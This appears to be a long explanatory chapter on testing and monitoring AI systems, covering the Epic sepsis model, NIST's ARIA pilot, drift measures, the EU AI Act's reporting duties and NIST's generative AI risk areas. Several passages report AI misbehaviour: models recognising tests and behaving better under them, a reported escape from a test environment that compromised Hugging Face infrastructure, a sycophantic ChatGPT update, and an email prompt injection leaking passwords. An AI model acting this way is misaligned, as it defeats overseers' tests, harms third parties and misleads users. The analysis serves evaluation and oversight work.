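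Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic's figure therefore partly measured agreement with doctors who had already noticed the illness, the same problem as in the invented alert.

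Later studies made this explanation more convincing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. The model also performed worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Across the outside evaluations that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so a hospital could match Epic's best figure but could not know in advance whether it would.

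Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

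| Health system | AUC | Threshold score needed to catch 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

This time Epic's reported AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 held up, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. At every site, at least 74% of the flags were still false.

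The last column of the table also matters. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, 60% of the remaining cases is therefore at most about 42% of all cases. The study also counted only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so the results omit any patient whom both the model and the staff missed.

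As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 organisations still used the first version of the model, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. Wong and colleagues recommend that every health system validate the model locally.

One way to do this is a *silent test*, in which the software scores real patients but staff don't see the scores. The fictional hospital has 600 sepsis cases a year, so a three-month silent test would cover about 150. If the alert caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. Among the 75 or so older patients, a catch rate of 45% would have a margin of about 11 points, which is precise enough to show that the alert falls short of a 70% minimum. A silent test is easiest before release, because nobody loses a warning they already depend on. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test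 both of Epic's versions silently side by side, but the hospitals were already using the alerts for patient care.

### Three levels of testing in NIST's ARIA pilot

A silent test can't show how nurses respond to phone calls, because no calls are made. Chatbots are even harder to test, because their users write the inputs as well as act on the outputs, and many questions have no single right answer. NIST set up the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to study "the combined system of models and people" (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*).

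NIST's report *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, November 2025) states that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application addressed one or more of three scenarios. The tasks were harmless, but each represented a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | What the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing later episodes | Giving people easier access to dangerous information, for example about biological materials |
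| Meal Planner | Adapt recipes to diets and allergies | Working less well for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Stating false information with confidence |

Every application then went through three levels of testing.

*Model testing* used fixed prompts to check whether the application did what its developer claimed. For the meal planner, NIST (2025) lists eight requests, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They include requests for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease, and one for the food "the more raw, the better".

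In *red teaming*, people tried to make the application break its rules, which NIST calls guardrails. It could do so by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, for example by refusing to discuss a series at all. In the travel scenario, red teamers tried to get it to invent landmarks or give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how obvious the failures were.

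In *field testing*, ordinary people chose their own series, meal or trip and talked to the application until they had what they needed. They then rated how helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying the information was, and reported whether it had contained spoilers, conflicted with their diet or been untrue. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Schwartz and colleagues call these "quasi-real world conditions", which is a fair description because NIST supplied the task and participants did not have to follow the application's advice.

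Seven trained annotators read 508 of the resulting dialogues and made 1,582 sets of judgements. They looked for broken guardrails, outdated or superfluous information and unnatural conversation. The pilot therefore has views of the same field-testing dialogue from both the person who took part and somebody who read it later.

NIST did not allow participants to advertise their involvement or make claims about their performance. This removes one motive for tuning an application to the test, though it also gives companies less reason to take part.

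### How the index combines the scores

NIST brings the results together in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). The index measures how well an application keeps working across different settings and users' expectations. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how to calculate it:

1. Convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk.
2. Summarise the answers to each question across all the dialogues at one level of testing.
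3. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators' labels and another for the users' ratings. This is a mean, except that the ratings from field testers use the median.
4. Take the mean of those two scores to get a score for the level. Model testing has only annotators' labels, because no user took part.
5. Take the highest of the three level scores as the overall score.

The table shows the last steps applied to two of the published examples. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task.

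| Application and level | Annotators' labels | Users' ratings | Score for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel: fixed prompts | 0.72 | none | 0.72 |
| Travel: red teamers | 3.52 | 2.24 | 2.88 |
| Travel: ordinary users | 3.06 | 1.67 | 2.36 |
| **Travel: overall** | | | **2.88** |
| Meals: fixed prompts | 6.30 | none | 6.30 |
| Meals: red teamers | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Meals: ordinary users | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
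| **Meals: overall** | | | **6.30** |

The travel application looked much safer with fixed prompts than with ordinary users, scoring 0.72 on the index against 2.36. Some of that increase could come from the index itself, because annotators answered five questions about the fixed-prompt dialogues and seven about the field-testing dialogues. But on the five shared questions, their average still rose from 0.72 to 2.13. A developer who had run only the fixed-prompt test would have underestimated the problems.

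For the meal planner, the scripted test gave a worse result than field testing, 6.30 against 2.80. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators spotted, the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people really plan meals. Missed faults can't explain most of the gap, because the annotators also judged the field-testing dialogues much more favourably, with their average on the shared questions falling from 6.30 to 2.84. The other two explanations fit the scores better. Eight requests about one barbecue are also a narrow basis for judging a meal planner.

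Taking the maximum in the last step stops two good results from hiding a bad one. With a mean, the meal planner's overall score would be 4.16, and a reader might not look for the cause. But taking the maximum makes the overall score depend entirely on one level, which may have the least data. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples.

In the earlier steps, averaging can still hide a serious fault. The travel application scored 3.00 for broken guardrails in the scripted test, but close to zero on the other four questions, so its level score was 0.72. Averaging also gives a recipe that contains nuts no more weight than a conversation that sounds unnatural, even though only the recipe could kill somebody. NIST plans to explore giving the questions different weights.

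The choice between mean and median can matter as much. In the third published example, a TV application, field testers' ratings were 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on the fourth and 0.00 on the fifth, which gives a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. The application's overall score is 4.29, from field testing, but using the mean would make it 3.55, from red teaming. The 0.00 was for spoilers, so the median gave no weight to the users' report that the application had done its main job.

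Someone who uses CoRIx should therefore read the whole tree of scores, as NIST intends. In *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, NIST planned for the index to cover all seven of its characteristics of trustworthy AI. The pilot covered only one, validity and reliability, so a low score does not show that an application is safe as NIST defines it.

### When annotators can't tell

The index depends on people recognising a violation when they see one. Four annotators made 964 risk judgements, which NIST breaks down as follows.

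| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Yes | 185 |
| No | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| Not reached, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 |

Of the 741 judgements that reached the question, 25% were "yes" and 15% were undecided. The violation rate is therefore between 25% and 40%, depending on how many of the undecided cases were violations. More dialogues of the same kind would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the judging.

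Annotators may be unable to decide whether an answer about *Friends* is a spoiler. They have to know the series and the episode the user has reached, and a hint may spoil the plot for one viewer but not for another. According to NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, the method "seeks to account for assessor subjectivity". NIST also gives figures for calibrated judgements, with 49 violations (18%), 218 non-violations and no undecided cases. Annotators generally calibrate by comparing their judgements until they apply the same standard. This makes judgements more consistent, but a group can also agree on a standard that the people affected would reject. The published totals don't show how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue, which would help readers judge the scores.

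Users and annotators can disagree as well. Field testers of the TV application reported no spoilers, while annotators gave the same level of testing a score of 3.26 for broken guardrails. Annotators also count withheld information as a violation, which a user may never notice, so a low complaint rate in a field test is weak evidence that the system works.

NIST has begun to turn the pilot into guidance for others. Its *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published on 18 September 2026, sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for people who want to plan their own. An organisation that follows the manual will still have to choose its own tasks, testers and limits, and decide how many trials are enough. A month before the manual, NIST released a draft of a broader framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification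 and validation. It took comments on the draft until 6 October.

### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the failure rate of a system that has not failed in testing. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%, because a system that fails once in 100 uses would still pass all 300 about 5% of the time. The tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

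| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% | 10 |

A single failure in n trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. After fixing the fault, the developer needs 300 new trials without a failure to bring the bound back to 1%. Repeating the original 300 is not enough, because the developer has now fitted the system to them.

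The rule also explains why field tests with people rarely reveal uncommon harms. The published CoRIx examples draw on 19 field testers. Even if none of them had encountered a particular fault, up to 15% of users could still encounter it. A company can run 300,000 scripted prompts overnight, but it could not recruit that many field testers without in effect releasing the product. More realistic tests therefore usually have to be smaller, and an organisation needs both large scripted tests and small field tests.

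The bound holds only if the trials resemble use. Suppose all 300 trials were in English, and 10% of users write in other languages. Let w be the share of use that the test left out, p the failure rate in the part it covered and q the rate in the part it didn't. The failure rate in use is

(1 − w)p + wq

The trials put an upper limit of about 1% on p but don't measure q. If the system fails in 20% of the other conversations, the overall rate is up to 2.9%. If it always fails there, the overall rate is up to 10.9%, which is the only limit the test can guarantee. More trials in English would hardly lower this limit, since even a million would leave it at about 10%. Thirty trials in other languages would be far more useful. Drift after release can also make the limit outdated.

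Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a tester rewrites each of 30 questions in ten ways, and the system either handles all ten versions of a question or fails on all ten, the 300 trials provide only 30 independent pieces of evidence. The bound is then about 10%. NIST's eight barbecue prompts have this problem, since a model could reuse one safe hamburger recipe for several of them.

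Testers also have to notice the failures. If they recognise only a share d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(nd). With 300 trials, testers who miss half of all failures can conclude only that the rate is below about 2%. If annotators can't decide in 15% of cases, it is unclear how many trials were free of failures.

The rule of three doesn't apply to red teaming, because attackers choose the inputs most likely to make the system fail. Ordinary users may almost never see a failure even if 30% of the attacks succeed, and a more skilled attacker might still succeed where every red-team attack failed. Red teaming is useful for finding faults to fix, but the number of successful attacks depends more on the attackers' skill and effort than on everyday risk.

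### Harmless tasks and models that notice the test

NIST used television plots in place of dangerous information because some risks can't be tested directly. For instance, it won't run evaluations with real personal data. Schwartz and colleagues argue that a stand-in task lets testers study how people extract protected information without harming anyone. NIST can also share the resulting dialogues and reuse the task, which it could hardly do if the task involved instructions for growing a pathogen.

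The argument works best when the same mechanism protects both kinds of information. An application that stops following its instructions after twenty messages will probably do so whether they concern *Friends* or a patient's medical history. But developers often train models specifically to refuse questions about weapons and rarely train them to protect plot twists, so a model could leak spoilers and still protect dangerous information well. A model could also protect spoilers but leak dangerous information, because someone who wants to make a weapon will try harder and for longer than a volunteer who wants to know how a series ends. A score on the stand-in task is a reason to investigate the real risk, but it can't replace a controlled test by people with the right expertise and security.

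Low stakes also change how users behave. A field tester pretending to have a nut allergy may check a recipe's ingredients less carefully than someone who has one. A tester who says they would cook the meal is only stating an intention. The pilot was in English. Its applications could not carry information about a user from one session to the next, so it couldn't capture harms that develop over months, such as users growing dependent on a chatbot or no longer checking its answers.

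Another problem is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed this deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, since its training data may include many published tests and discussions of them. Epic's sepsis model can't do this, because it only calculates a score from a patient's readings.

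Good test results are hard to interpret if a model behaves better whenever it detects a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a July 2026 incident in which a model had attacked a real software project, newer models attacked less, but their output more often described the situation as a test. They may have become safer, better at detecting tests, or both.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of 300 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 trials are informative, so a result with no failures bounds its failure rate in use at about 10% instead of 1%. If the model recognises every trial, the same result sets no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised, and running more trials with the same cues won't help.

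Some tests are easier for a model to detect than others. Eight requests in a row for the same hamburgers look like a script, and a red teamer's tricks look like an attack. Requests from ordinary people are probably the hardest to tell apart from real use, which is another reason for field testing. Developers can also replay real requests from an earlier version of the product, with users' permission and personal details removed. They can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. If the model writes out its reasoning, they can check whether it contains remarks about being tested, though a model may detect a test without any such remark. Examining a model's internal workings, as Wasil and colleagues proposed, might eventually reveal such cases.

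A developer can also compare the failure rate in its tests with the rate in the first weeks of a staged release. If the system fails clearly more often in use, the test cases may have been unrepresentative, or the model may have recognised them as tests and behaved differently. New test cases would fix the first problem but might not fix the second. Until the developer knows the cause, the original results give it little reason to widen the release.

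## Monitoring and responding after release

A developer can compare failures in tests with failures in use only if somebody records what happens in use. A tester usually knows the right answer to each test question, but the people monitoring a live system may wait months to learn whether an output was right, or may never find out.

### What monitoring has to detect

At least five things can change after release, and the hospital would need different records to notice each of them.

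| What changes | Example with the sepsis alert | Where the hospital could notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The hospital admits more older patients | Admission records, straight away |
| Relation between inputs and outcomes | A new strain of bacteria causes sepsis with only a mild fever | Later diagnoses |
| Users' behaviour | Nurses start to dismiss alerts unread | Phone logs, observation on the ward |
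| Attacks | Somebody alters readings to keep a patient's score low | Security logs, comparison with bedside monitors |
| Effects on people who never use the system | A patient with a stroke waits while the nurse answers a false alarm | Waiting times and complaints across the ward |

Changes in the inputs are the easiest to detect, because the hospital can compare patients' ages without knowing who turned out to have sepsis. Harm to the stroke patient is much harder to detect, because the alert's logs contain nothing about it. Attackers try to leave no trace, so UNESCO asks project teams to explain in advance how they would know if somebody had corrupted the data or manipulated the system.

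### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties people face when monitoring AI systems after release. NIST released the report (NIST AI 800-4) on 9 March, according to its *New Report*. The team held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring. They also listed gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions.

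| Category | What it covers | Some of the gaps and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Detecting drift, lack of correct answers to check against |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each changes the other |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
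| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Complex and changing rules, little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | No settled measures, incident logs that miss diffuse harm |

In every category, practitioners lacked trusted standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Monitoring is also harder because developers and deployers each know things the other doesn't. If employees use AI through personal accounts, their employer may not know there is anything to monitor.

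The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Two of the workshops were by invitation, for people who already knew the subject, so organisations that do no monitoring were probably under-represented. The literature search started from papers that NIST's experts had suggested, and ended in June 2025. Rao and colleagues found that human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, and suggest that researchers may be neglecting the subject. Another explanation is that the invited experts may have been unusually interested in it. Rao and colleagues didn't measure any deployed systems, so the study can't show which monitoring methods work or how much harm they prevent.

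### A drift measure and its blind spots

One common way to detect changed inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check credit-scoring models. An analyst sorts the inputs into categories, such as age bands, and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the expected share of category i, usually its share at release, and aᵢ is its actual share now. A category whose share hasn't changed adds zero. Any other category adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one category can't cancel out a fall in another.

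Suppose half of the hospital's patients were 65 or older when it introduced the alert, and 70% are now.

- Older patients add (0.7 − 0.5) · ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.067.
- Younger patients add (0.3 − 0.5) · ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.102.

The index is therefore about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor shift, one between 0.1 and 0.25 deserves a closer look, and a higher one is a major shift. These limits are conventions and don't measure harm. The shift matters here because the alert catches 75% of sepsis cases among younger patients but only 45% among older ones. If sepsis cases shift in the same way as admissions, the overall catch rate falls from 60% to 54%, and the alert misses 276 of 600 cases a year, up from 240. If the alert worked equally well for both groups, the index would still be 0.17, but the catch rate would not fall.

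The index can also stay at zero while the system gets worse. Suppose the alert never goes off for the 2,000 patients a year who have a mild fever and a normal pulse, and 2% of them have sepsis. A new strain of bacteria then raises that share to 5%, so the alert misses 100 sepsis cases a year in this group instead of 40. The index for temperature and pulse doesn't change, because the readings look the same as before.

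The index can also stay low when a rare group grows sharply. If patients with weakened immune systems go from 1% of admissions to 2%, the index is only 0.007. In small samples, chance alone can push the index up. For a ward with 100 patients a week, sorted into ten categories, it would average about 0.09 even if nothing had changed, and would pass 0.1 in roughly one week out of three.

The hospital needs enough diagnoses to find out about the new bacteria. It has about 50 sepsis cases a month. Suppose the share of cases the alert catches drops from 60% to 50%, and the hospital sets its monitoring alarm so that chance alone would trigger it in one check out of 20. A check on one month's cases has about a 40% chance of detecting the drop. A check on three months' cases has about an 80% chance, but by then the alert has missed about 15 more patients than it would have at the old rate.

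Other deployers wait much longer. A bank may need a year or more to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An effective system can also appear less accurate than it is. If a nurse responds to an alert and early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the hospital will count a useful alert as a false one. One workshop participant asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects drift monitoring, and Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the unsolved barriers.

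### From alarm to redress

Detecting a problem helps only if someone then acts. Another participant said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had turned up an anomaly. UNESCO asks teams to write that plan in advance. For each possible harm, they should describe the extreme cases that would warrant stopping the system immediately and the cases that would warrant investigation and redress. They must also justify how long redress would take and explain how they will guarantee that the harm won't happen again. A written rule is valuable because the manager who would have to stop a system may be the one who argued for buying it.

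The hospital's plan might include these rules:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Alerts go to the wrong patient's nurse, or scores keep appearing after the data feed has stopped | Switch the alert off at once and score patients by hand |
| The catch rate over three months falls below 53% | Start an investigation within a week |
| The index for age rises above 0.25 | Recalculate the expected catch rate from the results for each age group |

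Stricter *alarm thresholds* produce fewer false alarms but delay the real ones. If the hospital tracks 20 independent measures every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be at least one false alarm in 64% of weeks. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, as nurses do with false sepsis alerts. It makes sense to set sensitive thresholds for the few measures linked to deaths and less sensitive ones for the rest.

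The team should begin an investigation with whatever is quickest to check, usually the data feed and recent software updates. It needs to preserve the logs and record which model version was running, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

A *rollback* replaces the current version with an earlier one. It works if an update caused the fault and somebody has kept the old version, but customers of an online service can't count on the old version being kept. If new bacteria caused the problem, the old version will fail too, and the hospital has to restrict the alert or shut it down. A workshop participant pointed out that a developer can't recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

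*Notice* and *redress* are for people the system has already harmed. Suppose a fault in a recruitment tool wrongly rejected applicants for six weeks. The employer can rerun the applications, write to everyone whose result changes and offer them an interview. If this takes three months, the jobs will probably have gone to others, so UNESCO's demand for a justified time limit is useful. The demand for a guarantee against repetition is unrealistic, since nobody can promise that a fault will never return. But a team can add the failed cases to its tests, so that a later version with the same fault won't pass.

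Finally, the organisation *revises the risk assessment*. If the hospital estimated 240 missed cases a year and the true figure is 300, it has to repeat its comparison with the 60 late treatments under the old routine.

### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI went through most of these steps in public. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a quick fix, and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April.

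OpenAI's account of 2 May explains why its pre-release checks had not prevented this. The standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have made the problem worse because people often reward agreement. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

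Monitoring led to a change within days. But users were also complaining on social media, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI's internal monitoring would have been enough on its own. A fault that pleases people is unlikely to show up in satisfaction ratings, and a subtler version of this one might have lasted for months. OpenAI's public explanations gave general notice of the fault. Redress would have been much harder, because OpenAI would have had to search private conversations to find people who had acted on bad advice.

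### Monitoring and reporting under the EU AI Act

OpenAI chose to publish what had gone wrong. Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act make monitoring and reporting legal duties for providers of high-risk systems.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime (SpringLex, *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers*, 2024). The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Providers use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. They must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

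Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The deadline ranges from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The provider usually has 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

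For medical devices such as the sepsis alert, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries under the EU's medical device rules. A manufacturer would therefore report a death after a missed alert under those rules, while evidence that the alert discriminated against older patients could fall under Article 73.

Both articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's July regulation amending the Act postponed only the parts on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems, and the main obligations of providers and deployers. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, accordingly lists monitoring and incident reporting as in force for AI in regulated products.

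The articles have little practical effect yet, because providers are supposed to check their systems against requirements that don't yet apply. The deployers' duty to monitor a system and tell the provider about serious incidents is also postponed, so the AI Act doesn't yet oblige a hospital to report what it sees. Under another amended article, the Act won't cover high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed parts take effect unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts nearly every system on sale today, though providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

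The guidance is also late. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 on 26 September 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it had not published the final guidance by July 2026. The Act originally required a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. Under the European Union's amendments, the Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties take effect. The amendments also change where some reports go. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

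General-purpose models have their own reporting rules, which may also leave gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

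### What incident databases can show

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and MIT's AI Incident Tracker provide good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, and often of how it happened. A single well-described case may be enough to justify a new test.

Incident databases can't show how often a harm happens, because they record neither how many people use a system nor how many incidents go unreported. Suppose one system causes 1,000 incidents a year, of which 1% reach a database, and another causes 200, of which 10% do. The database would contain 10 reports about the first system and 20 about the second, so the system with fewer incidents would appear to have twice as many. A rise in reports over time may likewise reflect more users or more interest from journalists.

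The databases also apply different criteria, and "AI incident" has no settled definition, as Rao and colleagues report from the literature. Like other incident records, they are more likely to include newsworthy events than slow or thinly spread harm. Mandatory reports under Article 73 could eventually fill some of these gaps, but they go to authorities and are not automatically made public.

### Privacy, staff time and reasons not to look

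Monitoring reduces users' privacy. Logs from a therapy chatbot contain some of the most sensitive information people write down, and removing names may not be enough, because times and details can still identify someone. An organisation can protect users by keeping only totals and deleting the conversations, but then it can't trace the people a fault has harmed. A reasonable compromise is to keep detailed logs under tight access rules for a short, fixed period, based on how long faults usually take to surface.

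Monitoring also takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and one in 10,000 contains a harmful answer. If staff read a random 1% of the conversations at two minutes each, they spend about 333 hours a day and find one harmful answer on average. If software instead screens every conversation, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, staff read about 1,090 conversations in 36 hours and find 90 harmful answers. But the software has to process everyone's conversations, and staff still need to read a small random sample to find the kinds of harm it fails to recognise.

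The hardest problem may be that organisations have little reason to look for their own faults. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that customers may not want to pay for monitoring and that companies lack incentives to report incidents. Discovering a fault can lead to repairs, bad publicity and lawsuits that a company might have avoided by not looking. Article 73 could strengthen the motive not to look, because the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of an incident. Article 72 works against that motive by requiring providers to monitor their systems. An authority could enforce this duty by comparing a provider's reports with complaints from hospitals, employers and patients about the same system. If users have repeatedly complained about serious harm and the provider has reported nothing, the authority has good reason to inspect the provider's monitoring.

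## General-purpose models and agents without a fixed use

People need to know what a system is supposed to do in order to list its harms, design its tests, look up its legal class or monitor it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same language model can suggest dinners, draft contracts and find flaws in software, and its developer may sell access to thousands of companies without seeing how they plan to use it. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that it is difficult to identify all the capabilities, uses and risks of such models.

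Even a deployer who knows an agent's task can't list in advance the steps it will take. In an agent, software gives a language model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or an email account. The model outputs a next step, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. With ten tools and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of tools, too many to check beforehand. Longer tasks are also more likely to include an unsafe step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a task of 200 steps has about an 18% chance of including at least one.

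The HLEG Guidelines suggest a partial answer, because they tie the size of a risk to what a system can do. A developer can test much of what a model can do before anyone decides how to use it. The developer could therefore set a minimum level of protection based on capability, and each deployer could add safeguards for its own use. But the Guidelines don't specify how to measure capability or which safeguards each level requires.

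### NIST's twelve risk areas

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse. It also suggests more than 200 actions, by Dhiman's count, and links them to the four functions of the AI RMF.

The table applies the twelve areas to the same model in two products: a recipe helper that can only write text, and an agent that can read a company's email, change its software and pay its invoices.

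| Risk area | Recipe helper | Agent in company systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A user asks about toxins instead of dinner | An employee uses it to research dangerous materials |
| Confabulation (confident false content) | An invented safe temperature for chicken | An invented figure in a payment |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Advice on an extreme fast | Threatening emails to customers |
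| Data privacy | A diet that reveals a user's illness | Staff records sent to an outsider |
| Environmental impacts | Energy for each answer | More energy, as each task takes many steps |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Poor results for some cuisines | Slower replies to customers with foreign names |
| Human-AI configuration (how people and the system work together) | A cook trusts it over an allergy label | Staff approve its actions unread |
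| Information integrity | A false health claim that users repeat | A false statement on the company's website |
| Information security | Little to steal or break | An email with hidden instructions that make it leak passwords |
| Intellectual property | Pages copied from a cookbook | Licensed code copied into a product |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Rarely relevant | Abusive images made through a company account |
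| Value chain and component integration | The supplier changes the model without notice | A faulty outside tool corrupts its work |

A recipe company that had considered only allergies could find several new harms in this list. NIST also notes that a risk can exist in the model, in a particular use, or across a whole economy, and that each level may need different safeguards. The developer can train the model to make up temperatures less often, and the company can limit how much the agent can spend. But neither can do much alone about thousands of organisations relying on the same model and making the same mistake at once.

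NIST covered only risks for which there was evidence in mid-2024, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This kept the profile grounded, but parts of it are now out of date. The information security entry covers attacks on AI systems and people's use of AI to attack computers. An agent that attacks an outsider while carrying out an innocent instruction doesn't fit well under any of the twelve headings. The weapons entry cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, but that research tested much weaker models than today's. NIST recommended continued assessment, which organisations that use the profile now have to do themselves.

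### Capability tiers in the EU Code of Practice

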